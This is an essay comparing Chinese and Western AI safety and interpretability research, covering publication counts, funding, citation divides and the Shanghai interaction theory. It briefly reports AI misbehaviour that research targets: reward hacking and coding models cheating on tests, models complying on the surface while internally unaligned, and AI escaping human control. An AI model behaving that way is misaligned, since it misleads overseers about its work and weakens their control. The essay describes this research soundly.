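### Severe risks

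The growth of Chinese safety research is easier to document than the reasons for it. One difficulty is that the Chinese term for AI safety, 人工智能安全, also covers AI security, so it can refer to preventing models from harming people or to defending them against hackers. Concordia AI excludes most security work from its counts and includes only papers about frontier models, meaning the most capable general models and some specialised ones with dangerous uses.

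By that definition, Chinese researchers released an average of 6 frontier safety papers a month between April and October 2023, and nearly 15 a month over the next six months. By mid-2026, the figure in Concordia's database had reached 50 to 60 a month, according to *Nathan Goes to China*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution based on host Nathan Labenz's two-week visit that July. Labenz estimates that the United States and other English-speaking countries produce between 50 and a few hundred papers a month, which could mean near parity or a large Western lead.

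Interpretability made up a very small share of the Chinese total in 2024. Concordia AI called it "relatively lacking" and found far more papers on alignment, the effort to make models act as people intend. Part of the gap came from the counting method, which excluded studies of smaller models such as GPT-2 small. Much Chinese interpretability research used such models. The figures are therefore poor evidence of how much interpretability research was done in China, but they suggest that little of it then focused on the most capable models.

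This had begun to change by 2026. Concordia AI's 2026 newsletter *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* includes mechanistic interpretability among the subjects of new safety papers. Labenz also sees a rise and discusses two papers from March 2026. *Mechanistic Origin of Moral Indifference in Language Models* starts from the worry that a model may comply on the surface while its internal representations remain unaligned, which is almost exactly the worry that motivates much of the Western community. *SafeSeek* tries to attribute safe behaviour to particular circuits.

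The Cognitive Revolution describes another project, presented at an event around the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The researchers worked on mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many smaller networks called experts. They hoped to confine hazardous abilities to certain experts, which an operator could then switch off. Labenz found the project strikingly similar to recent American work. The talk has no published paper, so nobody outside the project can yet judge how well the method works.

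Zhou Bowen, the director and chief scientist of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposed the best-known Chinese slogan about severe risk, the "45-degree line", in a speech at the same conference in 2024. It means that a model's safety should rise in step with its capability, so that plotting one against the other gives a line with a slope of one. Labenz thought Chinese models were visibly below the line in 2026 and met little disagreement in China.

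The line is weak as a measurement because neither capability nor safety has a natural unit, so its slope depends on the scale chosen for each axis. It works better as a rule for setting priorities: a laboratory that makes its models more capable should make a matching effort on safety. Interpretability could be part of that effort, but the rule does not require it.

Official opinion is divided on how urgent such risks are. A major state-affiliated think tank accepted in a report that artificial general intelligence might escape human control, but gave the problem medium-to-low priority because it thought this unlikely in the near term (summarised in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*). In September 2026, however, Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the misuse of AI in biology. A Chinese researcher who wants to study deception inside models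 can now cite official statements in support, which would have been harder in 2022.

### Why universities, and what follows from it

The Cognitive Revolution identifies China's lack of safety nonprofits as its deepest structural difference from the United States. In the United States, a few people with an unpopular idea can pursue it for years if they persuade one rich donor to fund them. Labenz found nothing comparable in China, where professors do the equivalent work. Concordia AI is a partial exception, but it is better known for policy analysis and model testing than for laboratory research.

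Concordia AI's 2024 report shows a similar pattern. It identified 11 key safety groups, each with at least one senior author who had guided three or more frontier safety papers. Most of the groups were in Beijing or Shanghai, and most were at universities, with a few at companies and state-backed laboratories. In eight of the groups, a senior safety author had won or been nominated for a best-paper award at a major conference, or ranked in the top 2% of the field by citations. These senior authors were established scientists who had added safety to their interests, unlike many of those who entered the Western field through MATS.

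Funding rules help keep the work inside institutions. To lead a project under the explainable AI programme, an applicant needs a senior professional title and experience of running basic research. In its 2025 guide, NSFC excludes postdoctoral researchers, graduate students and anyone without an employer registered with the foundation. Junior researchers can apply to NSFC's separate schemes for young scientists, but they too would normally need a post at a registered institution.

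The format of the grants probably also affects which topics get studied. Many directions in NSFC's 2026 guide have numerical targets. One project must design at least three biological components that survive extreme industrial conditions, and another must keep a simulated world from breaking basic physical laws more than 5% of the time. It is harder to set such targets for a proposal to find out whether a model has hidden aims, because the project might end without an answer. Professors can still pursue such questions with other funding, or alongside a project with more achievable goals.

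Working in universities also affects how people talk about AI safety. Labenz asked a professor who had published widely on the subject whether colleagues talked over lunch about how likely they thought a catastrophe was. The professor said they did not, and wondered whether Americans really did. The professor had not read the scenario "AI 2027" either, and considered it too political. This is a single conversation with someone Labenz agreed not to name, but it is consistent with a field in which people advance by publishing papers and winning grants.

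In Labenz's judgement, Chinese safety research entered universities sooner than American safety research did, so it had early access to students, established laboratories and peer review. It probably also avoided some of the quarrel over credit that Saphra and Wiegreffe describe, because China had no separate community on private forums for academics to quarrel with. But an academic field has fewer people who are free to spend five years on an idea that reviewers dislike, and people with that freedom helped develop both sparse autoencoders and circuits.

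### Do companies care, or only comply?

Chinese AI companies have a demanding regulator. According to The Cognitive Revolution, they deal with the Cyberspace Administration of China every week and sometimes every day, and a new AI service must pass a provincial and then a national review. In 2023 the government delayed the launch of chatbots for about six months while it wrote the standards. These companies have good reason to concentrate on what the reviewers check, and they may regard safety as a matter of satisfying the regulator.

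Other evidence supports this view. Concordia AI found that the safety projects of several Chinese industry associations in 2024 dealt mainly with content and data security. Some Chinese companies signed international commitments in Seoul that year to publish plans for managing severe risks, but did not publish them. Labenz reports that only five of ten Chinese companies release safety evaluations, and that Chinese models have weaker safeguards than the best American ones. He adds that leaving out OpenAI and Anthropic removes much of the difference.

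He thinks the plans are missing because companies and the government both accept that the government sets standards, and that a company would be overstepping if it published its own. If he is right, the lack of voluntary promises is only weak evidence of indifference.

Signs of real interest in AI safety became more common in 2026. In September and October alone, Concordia AI reported on a new safety department at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and on limits that the developer of the Kimi models placed on their use in cyberattacks. It also covered the staged release of the GLM-5.3 model and DeepSeek's efforts against reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task. According to The Cognitive Revolution, one large Chinese technology company runs an AI agent that reads American discussions of AI safety and writes a daily report on them.

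Some of this work would make commercial sense even for a company unconcerned about catastrophic risks. A coding model that cheats on its tests is a bad product, and a model that helps criminals can get its developer into trouble with the regulator. Chinese companies also do some of their research abroad. Concordia AI left ByteDance Research off its 2024 map of Chinese safety groups because the people who had done the relevant work were based in the United States.

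Some Chinese companies do interpretability research for reasons beyond regulatory compliance. China's published rules call for explainability in such general terms that a company could satisfy them without studying a model's internals. Alibaba's Qwen team studies its models' internals anyway, most likely because it hopes to build better models.

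## Where do the two communities publish, and how often do they cite each other?

Researchers in both groups now go to many of the same conferences, mainly NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, which cover machine learning as a whole, and ACL, which covers language processing. According to AI World's *Most ICLR papers written in China* (2026), Chinese institutions accounted for about 40% of author affiliations on poster papers at ICLR in 2026 and 30% on papers chosen for talks, while American institutions accounted for about 30% on poster papers and 40% on talks. Only 4% of papers are chosen for talks.

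Safety research has also moved into the large conferences. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found that safety papers at the conferences it covers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of accepted papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). A Chinese researcher who attends one of these conferences can now come across work that might have appeared only on a Western forum a few years ago.

### Where the venues differ

The Western safety community still publishes a lot of research on forums and lab websites. It also publishes at specialist workshops, such as BlackboxNLP and the mechanistic interpretability workshop at ICML. Citation studies often miss this work. For example, *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) leaves out workshop papers because workshops usually have higher acceptance rates.

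Chinese academics have less reason to publish on forums. The China Computer Federation issues a list of recommended conferences and journals, and *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* (Min, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) treats the list's top class as a mark of quality. The list probably influences where professors send their papers, and it does not include forum posts. Even ICLR was missing from the version used in *The AI research space*, which added it separately.

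Chinese-language journals are the hardest venues to compare. The Map of Science, a tool from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) for browsing the world's research literature, leaves out work available only in China-based journals, according to its *Documentation*. A Western researcher who reads only English would miss the same work, and nobody seems to have measured how much of it concerns interpretability.

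The shared conferences are also vulnerable to politics. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) describes the uproar in March 2026 when NeurIPS announced that it would not review or publish papers from institutions under US sanctions.

### The NeurIPS citation study

People can attend the same conference without reading each other's papers. In *One Venue, Two Conferences*, Zhao, Gu and colleagues (2022) looked for this pattern at NeurIPS. They collected 9,460 papers from 2012 to 2021 and searched for the authors' institutions in AMiner, a database run by a Chinese company. This left them with 5,422 papers, because AMiner had no information on any author of the other 4,038.

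They also removed large multinational laboratories, such as Google's, Microsoft's, Alibaba's and Huawei's, because the data usually do not show which office an author works in. Finally, they dropped papers from outside China, the United States and Europe, and papers with authors from more than one of these regions. That left 1,792 papers, about 19% of the original collection.

The last column of this table is each country's share of citations divided by its share of the papers. A ratio below 1 means the country's papers receive fewer citations than one might expect if authors paid no attention to nationality.

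| Citing papers | Cited papers | Share of the 1,792 papers | Share of citations | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | Chinese | 34% | 9% | 0.26 |
| American | American | 60% | 41% | 0.68 |
| Chinese | American | 60% | 34% | 0.57 |
| Chinese | Chinese | 34% | 21% | 0.62 |

American papers cited Chinese work about a quarter as often as expected. They cited European papers more often than Chinese ones, although the set contained about six times as many Chinese papers. Chinese papers cited American work a little over half as often as expected.

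A ratio of 1 is not a realistic standard here, because each country also cited its own work less than expected. The cited papers could come from outside NeurIPS. Many dated from earlier years, when China published less, and a good part of them belonged to none of the three regional groups.

It is safer to compare the two groups of authors with each other, since both could draw on the same literature. American papers cited 4.6 American papers for every Chinese one, while the ratio in Chinese papers was 1.6. The set contained about 1.8 American papers for every Chinese one, so Chinese authors cited the two countries roughly in proportion to the set. Since the older literature was more American, they probably favoured Chinese work somewhat, but much less than American authors favoured their own. On these numbers, most of the neglect was on the American side, although Zhao and colleagues describe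 it as mutual.

The filtering may have distorted the results. Chinese institutions had 13.6% of all NeurIPS papers in 2020 and 17.5% in 2021, but 34% of the filtered set. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a Chinese database probably covers Chinese authors better. Removing Google and Microsoft would also have lowered the American share. An inflated Chinese share makes American neglect of Chinese papers look worse in the ratios, but it has less effect on the comparison between American and Chinese authors.

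Leaving out joint papers probably also makes the divide look wider, because people who work with colleagues in the other country are the most likely to know its literature. But some American university laboratories consist largely of Chinese students, and the study counts their papers as American. If those students cite more Chinese work than other researchers in America do, the divide between the communities is wider than the figures show.

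The study's main limitation here is that it covers all of machine learning and gives no separate figure for interpretability. Its coverage also ends in 2021, two years before mechanistic researchers began submitting to academic conferences, so it includes very little work by the Western safety community. It supports a general expectation that Americans overlook Chinese papers, but it can't show how far this holds for interpretability researchers.

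Different interests could explain part of the gap. Zhao and colleagues mention software that tracks many people or objects through a video, an active subject in China that some North American researchers avoid because of concerns about biometric data. But research without such political content can also be cited mainly within one region. Deep forests, an alternative to neural networks developed at Nanjing University, had received over 600 citations, most of them Chinese.

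Min and colleagues found that the delay between American and Chinese research topics in AI had disappeared by 2018, which makes it less likely that Americans ignored Chinese papers because their topics were out of date. They also note that papers written jointly by researchers in the two countries receive more citations than papers from either country alone.

### What newer studies add

Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, used a far larger collection of papers, almost two million on AI from 1990 to 2021. They estimated how many citations and joint papers to expect between each pair of countries, given each country's totals and number of partners, and then measured how far the actual numbers differed from the estimates.

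Between 2000 and 2021, the numbers of citations and joint papers between researchers in the United States and China rose. But both stayed below the expected level, and the shortfall became more statistically significant over time. During the same period, Britain and Germany moved closer to the United States and further from China, while France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel moved closer to both.

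Gallo and colleagues' finding is better evidence of a general divide than the NeurIPS study, because it does not depend on one conference or on a filter that discards four-fifths of the papers. It is less informative about who ignores whom, because they add together the citations in both directions. Their AI papers also end in 2021, before language models became the main subject of interpretability research.

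In contrast, VoxChina's *AI Patents in the United States and China* reports that citations between the two countries' AI patents suggest continued but uneven integration. Companies may be following each other's technology more closely than academics follow each other's papers. But interpretability researchers mostly publish papers and posts, so the patent result probably has little bearing on them.

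Western fields can be insular too, as the split between mechanistic interpretability and natural language processing researchers showed. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) found that over 80% of collaborations took place within either AI safety or AI ethics, and that only a few authors connected the two fields, despite their overlapping concerns.

*From Insights to Actions* (2024) used citations to study how interpretability research influences the rest of natural language processing. A similar citation count by country would be the most useful missing evidence.

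### Who writes about AI safety?

ETO has published three sets of figures on English-language articles about AI safety. It counts an article towards each country where at least one author works, so a paper with authors in two countries counts twice. The "top-cited" columns cover the most-cited tenth of the articles.

| Period | Articles | US share | Chinese share | US share of top-cited | Chinese share of top-cited |
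|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 40% | 12% | 58% | 20% |
| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 30% | 12% | 44% | 18% |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 | 21% | 12% | 30% | 16% |

The first row comes from ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, the second from its *Still a drop in the bucket*, and the third from its current online almanac. The total for the last period is calculated from the published counts and shares.

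The apparent halving of the American share in two years is probably not a real decline. The second and third rows cover the same years, except that the third replaces 2018 with 2024. ETO reports that American output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024, so this change should have raised the count of American articles. Instead, the count falls from about 13,500, as implied by the second row, to 11,829 in the third. Most likely, ETO's data or methods changed between editions, or more articles now lack information about where their authors work. Such articles still count in the total, so they lower every country's share.

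The three American figures therefore do not show a trend, and the 40% and 21% measure different things. The ranking is more dependable, with the United States first and China second in every edition. Chinese output grew much faster, by 365% between 2019 and 2024. In the latest data, Tsinghua University had the most top-cited articles, with 145 to Carnegie Mellon's 126, but Carnegie Mellon's averaged more than twice as many citations.

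These articles also cover a much broader field than the safety research that Concordia AI counts. ETO uses a trained classifier to find them, and includes work on explainability, bias, and robustness to unusual or malicious inputs. A paper on why a credit-scoring model rejected an applicant would probably qualify. Chinese researchers seem to contribute a lot to this wider field, but we can't tell much from the figures about how many of them study the internals of language models.

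ETO's Map of Science allows a closer look. It sorts publications into nearly 92,000 clusters, using citation links and similarities in their text. One reader of a newsletter about Chinese AI safety searched it for safety topics and reported that Chinese authors had more than 10% of the papers in a cluster on explainability, but less than 10% in one on mechanistic interpretability. This is a single unverified comment, and the map's clusters change as ETO updates them, so it is at most a hint. The threshold is also low. In a cluster on graph neural networks, a popular technique for data about connected things, half the articles had a Chinese author, according to ETO's *What's hot in Chinese AI research?*

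Even if the observation is right, it has two possible explanations. Chinese researchers may have done little mechanistic work, or they may have done it but cited different papers and used different terms. The map groups papers by citation, so it would tend to put that work in another cluster, which makes the two explanations hard to tell apart.

### Three reference lists

Reference lists provide more concrete evidence, although the three used here are illustrations, not a representative sample. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey et al.) appeared in an academic journal, but it cites at least thirty posts from LessWrong and the Alignment Forum and at least ten items from Anthropic's Transformer Circuits pages. Researchers who follow only conferences and journals would have missed much of the literature cited in the review.

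Sharkey and colleagues cite little Chinese work. They cite a 2024 paper on conflicts between prompts and learned knowledge, led by Zhuoran Jin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. They do not cite the Peking University paper that introduced "knowledge neurons", which are said to express particular facts, or anything led by Zhengfu He of Xipeng Qiu's group at Fudan.

The omission of the work on knowledge neurons is the hardest to explain by subject matter, because the review cites the best-known Western paper on locating and editing facts. Sharkey and colleagues also leave out the interaction papers led by Qihan Ren and Jie Ren of Shanghai Jiao Tong University. This omission is easier to defend, because those papers mostly study how combinations of inputs affect the output, while the review is about internal mechanisms. But the review cites German work on Shapley interactions, which deals with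 a very similar problem.

The second list comes from *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026). Its lead authors work at the University of Hong Kong and Fudan University, and others work at Tsinghua, Tencent and several German, British and American universities. The team therefore extends beyond mainland China, which may partly explain why it read so widely.

Zhang and colleagues draw heavily on Western research in their survey. They cite Anthropic's papers on superposition, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing, and Western academic work on how models store facts. They also cite the logit lens, which its inventor described in a forum post in 2020, so at least some forum research reaches readers in China. The survey also cites the Peking University paper that the Western review leaves out.

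They use this literature for a somewhat different purpose. The survey presents interpretability as a practical toolkit for improving models and groups its applications under better alignment, better capability and greater efficiency, with no heading for auditing someone else's model. It lists six families of methods for locating a behaviour inside a model, and the interaction theory from Shanghai Jiao Tong is not among them.

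That theory has a largely separate literature. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2023) cites nineteen papers in its discussion of related work, of which seventeen come from the same group and two are Western studies of how inputs interact. In the introduction, Ren and colleagues also mention two well-known Western methods for matching a network's features to human concepts, but object that these rely on concepts people chose by hand. They don't mention the Circuits thread or superposition in either part. Their experiments are less isolated than their citations, since they tested the theory on Meta's OPT and LLaMA models as well as on Aquila, a Chinese model.

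Later work on the theory draws on the same sources. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026), which looks for interactions that different language models share, cites at least seven papers co-written by Quanshi Zhang, the group's leader. Specialists often cite themselves when developing a new theory, and many of these papers supply definitions or proofs that later ones need. But the theory is missing from the methods in the survey co-led from Fudan and from the Western review, so nationality can't be the only reason outsiders leave it out.

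## What is the interaction theory developed at Shanghai Jiao Tong University?

Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University claims that a few combinations of words or image regions can account for a network's output on a given input, even when parts of that input are missing. The group has published more than thirty papers on the theory, which uses mathematics from game theory.

### How to compute an interaction

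A researcher starts with a trained network and one input, such as a sentence, and chooses n words in it to study. The researcher then runs the network on all 2^n versions of the sentence that can be made by masking none, some or all of those words. Masking replaces a word with a neutral value that stands for "no information".

Each run gives one score, usually the log-odds of the correct answer. This is 0 when the model gives that answer a probability of one half, and it rises with the model's confidence. Subtracting the score of the fully masked sentence leaves u(T), the effect of showing only the words in the set T. The interaction of a set S is then

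I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) u(T), summed over every subset T of S,

where |S| is the number of words in S. The alternating signs remove whatever smaller sets of words already explain, which leaves the part of the score that appears only when all the words in S are visible. The economist John Harsanyi devised this quantity to measure what a group of players gains by cooperating. Ren, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, applied it to deep neural networks (DNNs).

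Suppose a model that rates film reviews gives these scores to the phrase "not bad":

| Visible words | Score u | Interaction I |
|---|---|---|
| "not" | −1 | −1 |
| "bad" | −2 | −2 |
| "not" and "bad" | +1 | +4 |

The last interaction is 1 − (−1) − (−2) = 4. Each word lowers the rating by itself, but the pair adds 4, because "not bad" is mild praise.

Shapley values divide each interaction equally among its words, so the Shapley value of a word is the sum of I(S)/|S| over all sets S that contain it. Here "not" gets −1 + 4/2 = 1 and "bad" gets −2 + 4/2 = 0. The two values add up to the correct total, but they don't show the joint effect. Someone who saw only the Shapley values might think that "bad" made no difference, although masking it would change the score from +1 to −1.

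Later papers by the group add OR interactions, which take effect when at least one member of a set is visible. For instance, a network might recognise a spotted dog from either of two patches of fur.

### What the group has proved

According to the universal matching theorem, the interactions reproduce the network's score on every masked version of the input. The score for any set of visible words equals the score of the fully masked input plus the interactions of all non-empty subsets of those words. When both words of "not bad" are visible, the sum is −1 − 2 + 4 = 1, which matches the network's score.

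The theorem is not very informative by itself, because it uses 2^n numbers to describe 2^n scores. Any function of the masks can be rewritten this way, including the output of a network with random weights. The more informative claim is that the interactions are sparse, meaning that nearly all of them are close to zero. If so, a few dozen numbers can approximate thousands of scores.

In their 2023 proof of sparsity, Ren and colleagues assume three conditions:

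- The network has no interactions among more than M inputs, where M is smaller than n.
- The average score, taken over all masks that leave the same number of inputs visible, never falls as that number rises.
- The average score does not collapse when inputs go missing. If the number of visible inputs drops from m to m′, the average must stay at or above (m′/m)^p times its earlier value, for some fixed p. With p = 1, hiding half the visible words can cost at most half of the average score.

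Under these conditions, the upper limit on the number of sizeable interactions normally grows like a power of n. In a later paper, the group puts that power at about 2 in practice. Doubling the number of words would then roughly quadruple the limit, whereas it squares the number of possible interactions.

The proof's limit becomes much higher if the positive and negative interactions among sets of the same size nearly cancel out. The group's *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations* (2025) notes that most interactions among many inputs do offset each other. The limit may therefore be weakest for large sets, though researchers can still count the interactions directly.

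Ren and colleagues also describe cases in which sparsity fails, such as judging whether a string of digits contains an odd number of ones. Every digit affects the answer, so a short list of combinations cannot account for the network's output. They conclude that sparsity comes from the task, not the network's architecture.

### Experiments on images, shapes and sentences

The group usually calls an interaction salient if its size is more than 5% of that of the largest interaction for the same input. By this standard, *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (Li and Zhang, 2023) found about 20 to 80 salient interactions per input. The networks it tested classified tabular data, handwritten digits, photographs of faces and three-dimensional shapes.

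Each shape was a point cloud, typically of 2,500 points, which the researchers grouped into eight to ten parts to keep the number of subsets manageable. In five motorbike examples, the combination of light, front wheel and middle frame always raised the network's score, while the combination of handle, front wheel and front frame usually lowered it.

For language models, Ren and colleagues took 1,000 sentences and chose ten words from each, which gives 1,024 subsets per sentence. The table shows how often the second condition held and, for sentences that met it, the average number of salient interactions and the average limit from the proof.

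| Model | Sentences meeting the second condition | Salient interactions | Proved limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 90% | 29 | 198 |
| LLaMA-7B | 85% | 51 | 293 |
| Aquila-7B | 87% | 30 | 184 |

About 3% to 5% of the possible interactions were salient, while the proof alone would have allowed 18% to 29%. Sentences that broke the second condition had more salient interactions, an average of 43 to 80, but these were still a small share of the total. Sparsity therefore seems more common than the theory can explain. However, the models were small and old, and the inputs were only ten words long.

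### How interactions change during training

In *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tracked interactions through the training of several image, text and point-cloud networks. Before training, most of the interaction strength was in medium-sized sets of inputs. In the first phase of training, the networks lost these interactions and came to rely on interactions among a few inputs. In the second phase, they gradually learned interactions among more inputs. This phase began at about the time performance on training data started to exceed performance on test data, the usual sign of overfitting.

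This result partly addresses the concern that the method would find similar patterns in an untrained network, since the interactions it finds there are distributed differently. The medium-sized sets may dominate at first partly because there are so many of them. Ten inputs, for example, contain 252 sets of five but only ten sets of one.

Ren and colleagues explain the second phase by treating training as the gradual fading of random noise. An interaction among k inputs is a sum of 2^k scores, so the variance of its noise is 2^k times that of a single score. The factor is 4 for a pair of words and 1,024 for ten words. A network can therefore reliably learn only interactions among a few inputs while the noise is strong.

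The predicted curves matched real networks well. But the researchers took the finished network's interactions as the target and, for each stage of training, chose the noise level that gave the best match. The theory therefore shows that fading noise could produce the observed pattern, but it did not predict that pattern in advance.

One follow-up paper, *Technical Report* (2025), tracks the number of interactions during training and how well they carry over to new data.

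### Applications to language models in 2026

*Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* compares pairs of open models on the same prompt. It counts an interaction as shared if it is salient in both models and pushes the score in the same direction. Each model had 2 to 22 shared interactions per prediction and 58 to 78 that were not shared. The shared ones involved fewer words and had stronger effects.

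Among the more advanced models, shared interactions accounted for 61% to 77% of the prediction score. These figures probably overstate the agreement, because the researchers let positive and negative effects cancel before calculating the shares, which removed much of the effect of the unshared interactions. They also picked target words that both models ranked highly, and used only 20 prompts from each of two datasets. They describe the results as preliminary.

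Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, studied what happens when the wording around a question changes in a way that should not matter. In one example, they asked which of four animals does not lay eggs and changed "Answers" in the prompt to "ANSWERS". The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06, and the model switched to a wrong answer.

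Even when the answer stayed the same, 60% to 80% of the salient interactions in their examples changed sign, more than doubled, or fell by more than half. Across 50 open models, sensitivity was lower in larger models, in models fine-tuned to follow instructions, and when the prompt included worked examples.

Qin and colleagues take this as evidence of hidden instability in the models. It could also mean that interactions are a fragile way to describe a model that is working normally. Interactions among many words were the least stable, which both explanations predict because those interactions add up the most scores and therefore the most noise. The two studies are compatible if a model has a few stable interactions and many unstable ones. That would make the short list less useful as an explanation, because much of it would depend on trivial details of the prompt.

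### Objections and the group's replies

Interactions depend on how researchers mask the input. There is no natural way to delete a patch from a photograph, so researchers must choose a neutral value to replace it. Li and Zhang used zero for handwritten digits, the average value for faces and the centre of the shape for point clouds. Jie Ren and colleagues acknowledged in their 2021 paper that sparsity depends partly on this choice, and they made small adjustments to the neutral values to make the interactions sparser. They argued that this was safe because the interactions match the network's scores exactly whatever the neutral values are.

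That reply defends the accuracy of the explanation but not the claim that networks are naturally sparse. OR interactions make this problem worse. Ten words give 1,024 recorded scores but about twice as many AND and OR interactions, so many different lists of interactions fit the scores equally well. The group's software searches for the list with the smallest total strength, and it may also treat small differences (up to 1% of the model's overall score) as noise. Some of the sparsity must come from this search. Li and Zhang appeal to Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are preferable. This is a sensible way to choose among explanations, but it does not show that the network works as the chosen explanation describes.

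The amount of computation required is a more practical obstacle. Ten words require 1,024 runs of the model, twenty about a million, and a hundred more than 10^30. The group usually selects about ten meaningful words and leaves the others visible as background. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* suggests treating phrases or whole sentences as single inputs, and points to faster methods from Berkeley. It also acknowledges that the researchers lacked the resources to test larger models, and that predicting one word may not reveal how a model reasons over many steps.

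The most serious objection is that the theory describes a network's behaviour, not its internal computation. Two networks that gave the same scores on every masked input would have identical interactions, even if they computed those scores in different ways. Ren and colleagues concede in the training paper that no single neuron needs to represent a given interaction. They also criticise other explanation methods, arguing that a method can match a network's output without finding its reasoning.

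Li and Zhang had asked whether an interaction might be "just a mathematical transformation", and they proposed four tests. A real concept should be one of a small number, recur across similar inputs, recur across networks trained for the same task, and consistently favour the same answer. Most of the trained networks they tested passed, but they also described extreme cases in which networks failed.

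These tests are worthwhile, since an arbitrary calculation would be unlikely to pass them all. They show that interactions can capture regularities in what a network responds to. But the tests can't establish how a network computes its answers, because two networks could share every such regularity and still compute theirs differently.

### Similar work in the West

Western researchers were also extending Shapley values to groups of inputs. The Shapley-Taylor index, published in 2020, sets a maximum group size. Its values equal Harsanyi interactions for groups below that size, and it divides the interactions of larger groups equally among the groups of maximum size within them. If the maximum is two, a three-word interaction of 6 adds 2 to each of the three pairs. Jie Ren and colleagues cited the index in 2021 and proved how it relates to their own measure.

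The closest parallel is *Learning to Understand*, by Kang, Erginbas and colleagues (2024) at the University of California, Berkeley. It uses the Möbius transform, another name for the same formula. In its example, a language model scored the review "Her acting never fails to impress" at +0.98, but at −0.96 when "never" was masked. "Never" and "fails" were each negative, but their interaction was strongly positive, as in "not bad".

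They wanted to find the important interactions without running the model 2^n times. Under certain assumptions, if only K interactions matter, their algorithm needs a number of runs roughly proportional to K times n. In practice, small fluctuations in a model's output caused large errors in the interactions, and the algorithm failed. Zhang's group used this same growth in noise to explain training.

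*SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) avoids the problem by using a Fourier transform, which does not magnify noise. The transform describes the score as a sum of terms whose signs depend on whether an even or odd number of words in a set is masked. To choose which words to mask, SPEX uses error-correcting codes, which engineers use to recover messages sent over noisy channels. Once the main terms are found, they can be converted back into Harsanyi interactions.

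SPEX can handle about 1,000 inputs, and it needs only a model's outputs, so it also works on closed models. The team tested OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on an altered version of the trolley problem in which the trolley heads away from the people on the track. The model gave the wrong answer 92% of the time. SPEX found a harmful interaction among the two uses of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

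*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cut the number of runs by a further factor of about ten. The team observed that when a large set of words has a strong interaction, smaller sets within it usually do too. Decision trees learn this kind of pattern well, so they trained trees to predict the model's scores on masked inputs and then extracted the interactions from the trees.

They also applied the method inside a Llama model, treating its attention heads as the inputs. They switched off different combinations of heads and measured the effect on the model's accuracy. Interactions between heads in the same layer were more important in later layers. This partly answers the objection about internal computation, because the same mathematics can describe which parts of a network depend on each other, though it doesn't explain what any of those parts does.

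The faster methods also have limits. SPEX can fail if the interactions are not sparse. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) adds that researchers had tried SPEX on only a handful of datasets. The paper also describes a "persistent semantic gap": the human annotations used to check SPEX listed words but did not record how they combine.

### Did the idea stay in China?

Berkeley researchers have cited the Shanghai group's work. In *SPEX*, Kang and colleagues cite three of the group's papers, including the sparsity proof, which they give as one reason to expect few important interactions. Butler and colleagues cite four and derive a formula that connects their method to Li and Zhang's OR interactions. In 2026, Zhang's group cited three Berkeley papers as an answer to the problem of how much computation the interactions require.

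This was a real exchange, but the Berkeley team probably did not depend on it. Both groups started from Harsanyi's work, and the faster algorithms came from signal processing. The Shanghai papers mainly provided evidence that the approach was likely to work.

The theory therefore spread outside China, but to specialists in attribution and signal processing, not to the Western safety community. The survey co-led from Fudan also omits it, so it may not have spread far within China either. Even the Tongji University study of prompt sensitivity has a senior author, Wen Shen, who worked on the sparsity proof in Shanghai.

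This probably has more to do with subject matter than nationality. The safety community worries most about models that behave well for the wrong reasons, and interactions can expose such a model only if it behaves differently from a trustworthy one on some of the masked prompts. Butler and colleagues present interaction methods as a first step that shows which inputs matter together, before other tools trace how the model uses them.

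The word "concept" can't have helped either. In the Shanghai papers it means a set of input variables that act together, while researchers who train sparse autoencoders look for concepts in a model's internal activity. A reader from that field could easily mistake the claim that networks encode a few dozen concepts per input for a claim about features, and then find no evidence for that in the experiments.

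## How did both sides come to look for facts and safety behaviour in particular neurons?

The interaction theory describes what a network responds to without looking inside it. In another line of work, Chinese researchers look for the few neurons that express a given fact. This work began with *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021), a paper from Peking University and Microsoft Research, where lead author Damai Dai was an intern. Within a year, American researchers were comparing their own methods with this work.

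### Knowledge neurons

Dai and colleagues started from an earlier proposal that an MLP works like a memory, in which neurons respond to certain inputs and add the information stored for them. For example, a few neurons might respond to a prompt asking for the capital of Ireland and make the model more likely to answer "Dublin".

To find such neurons, they gave BERT, a Google model that fills in blanks, sentences like "The capital of Ireland is ___". They scored each neuron with a method called integrated gradients:

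Attr(w) = w̄ × ∫₀¹ ∂P(αw̄)/∂w dα

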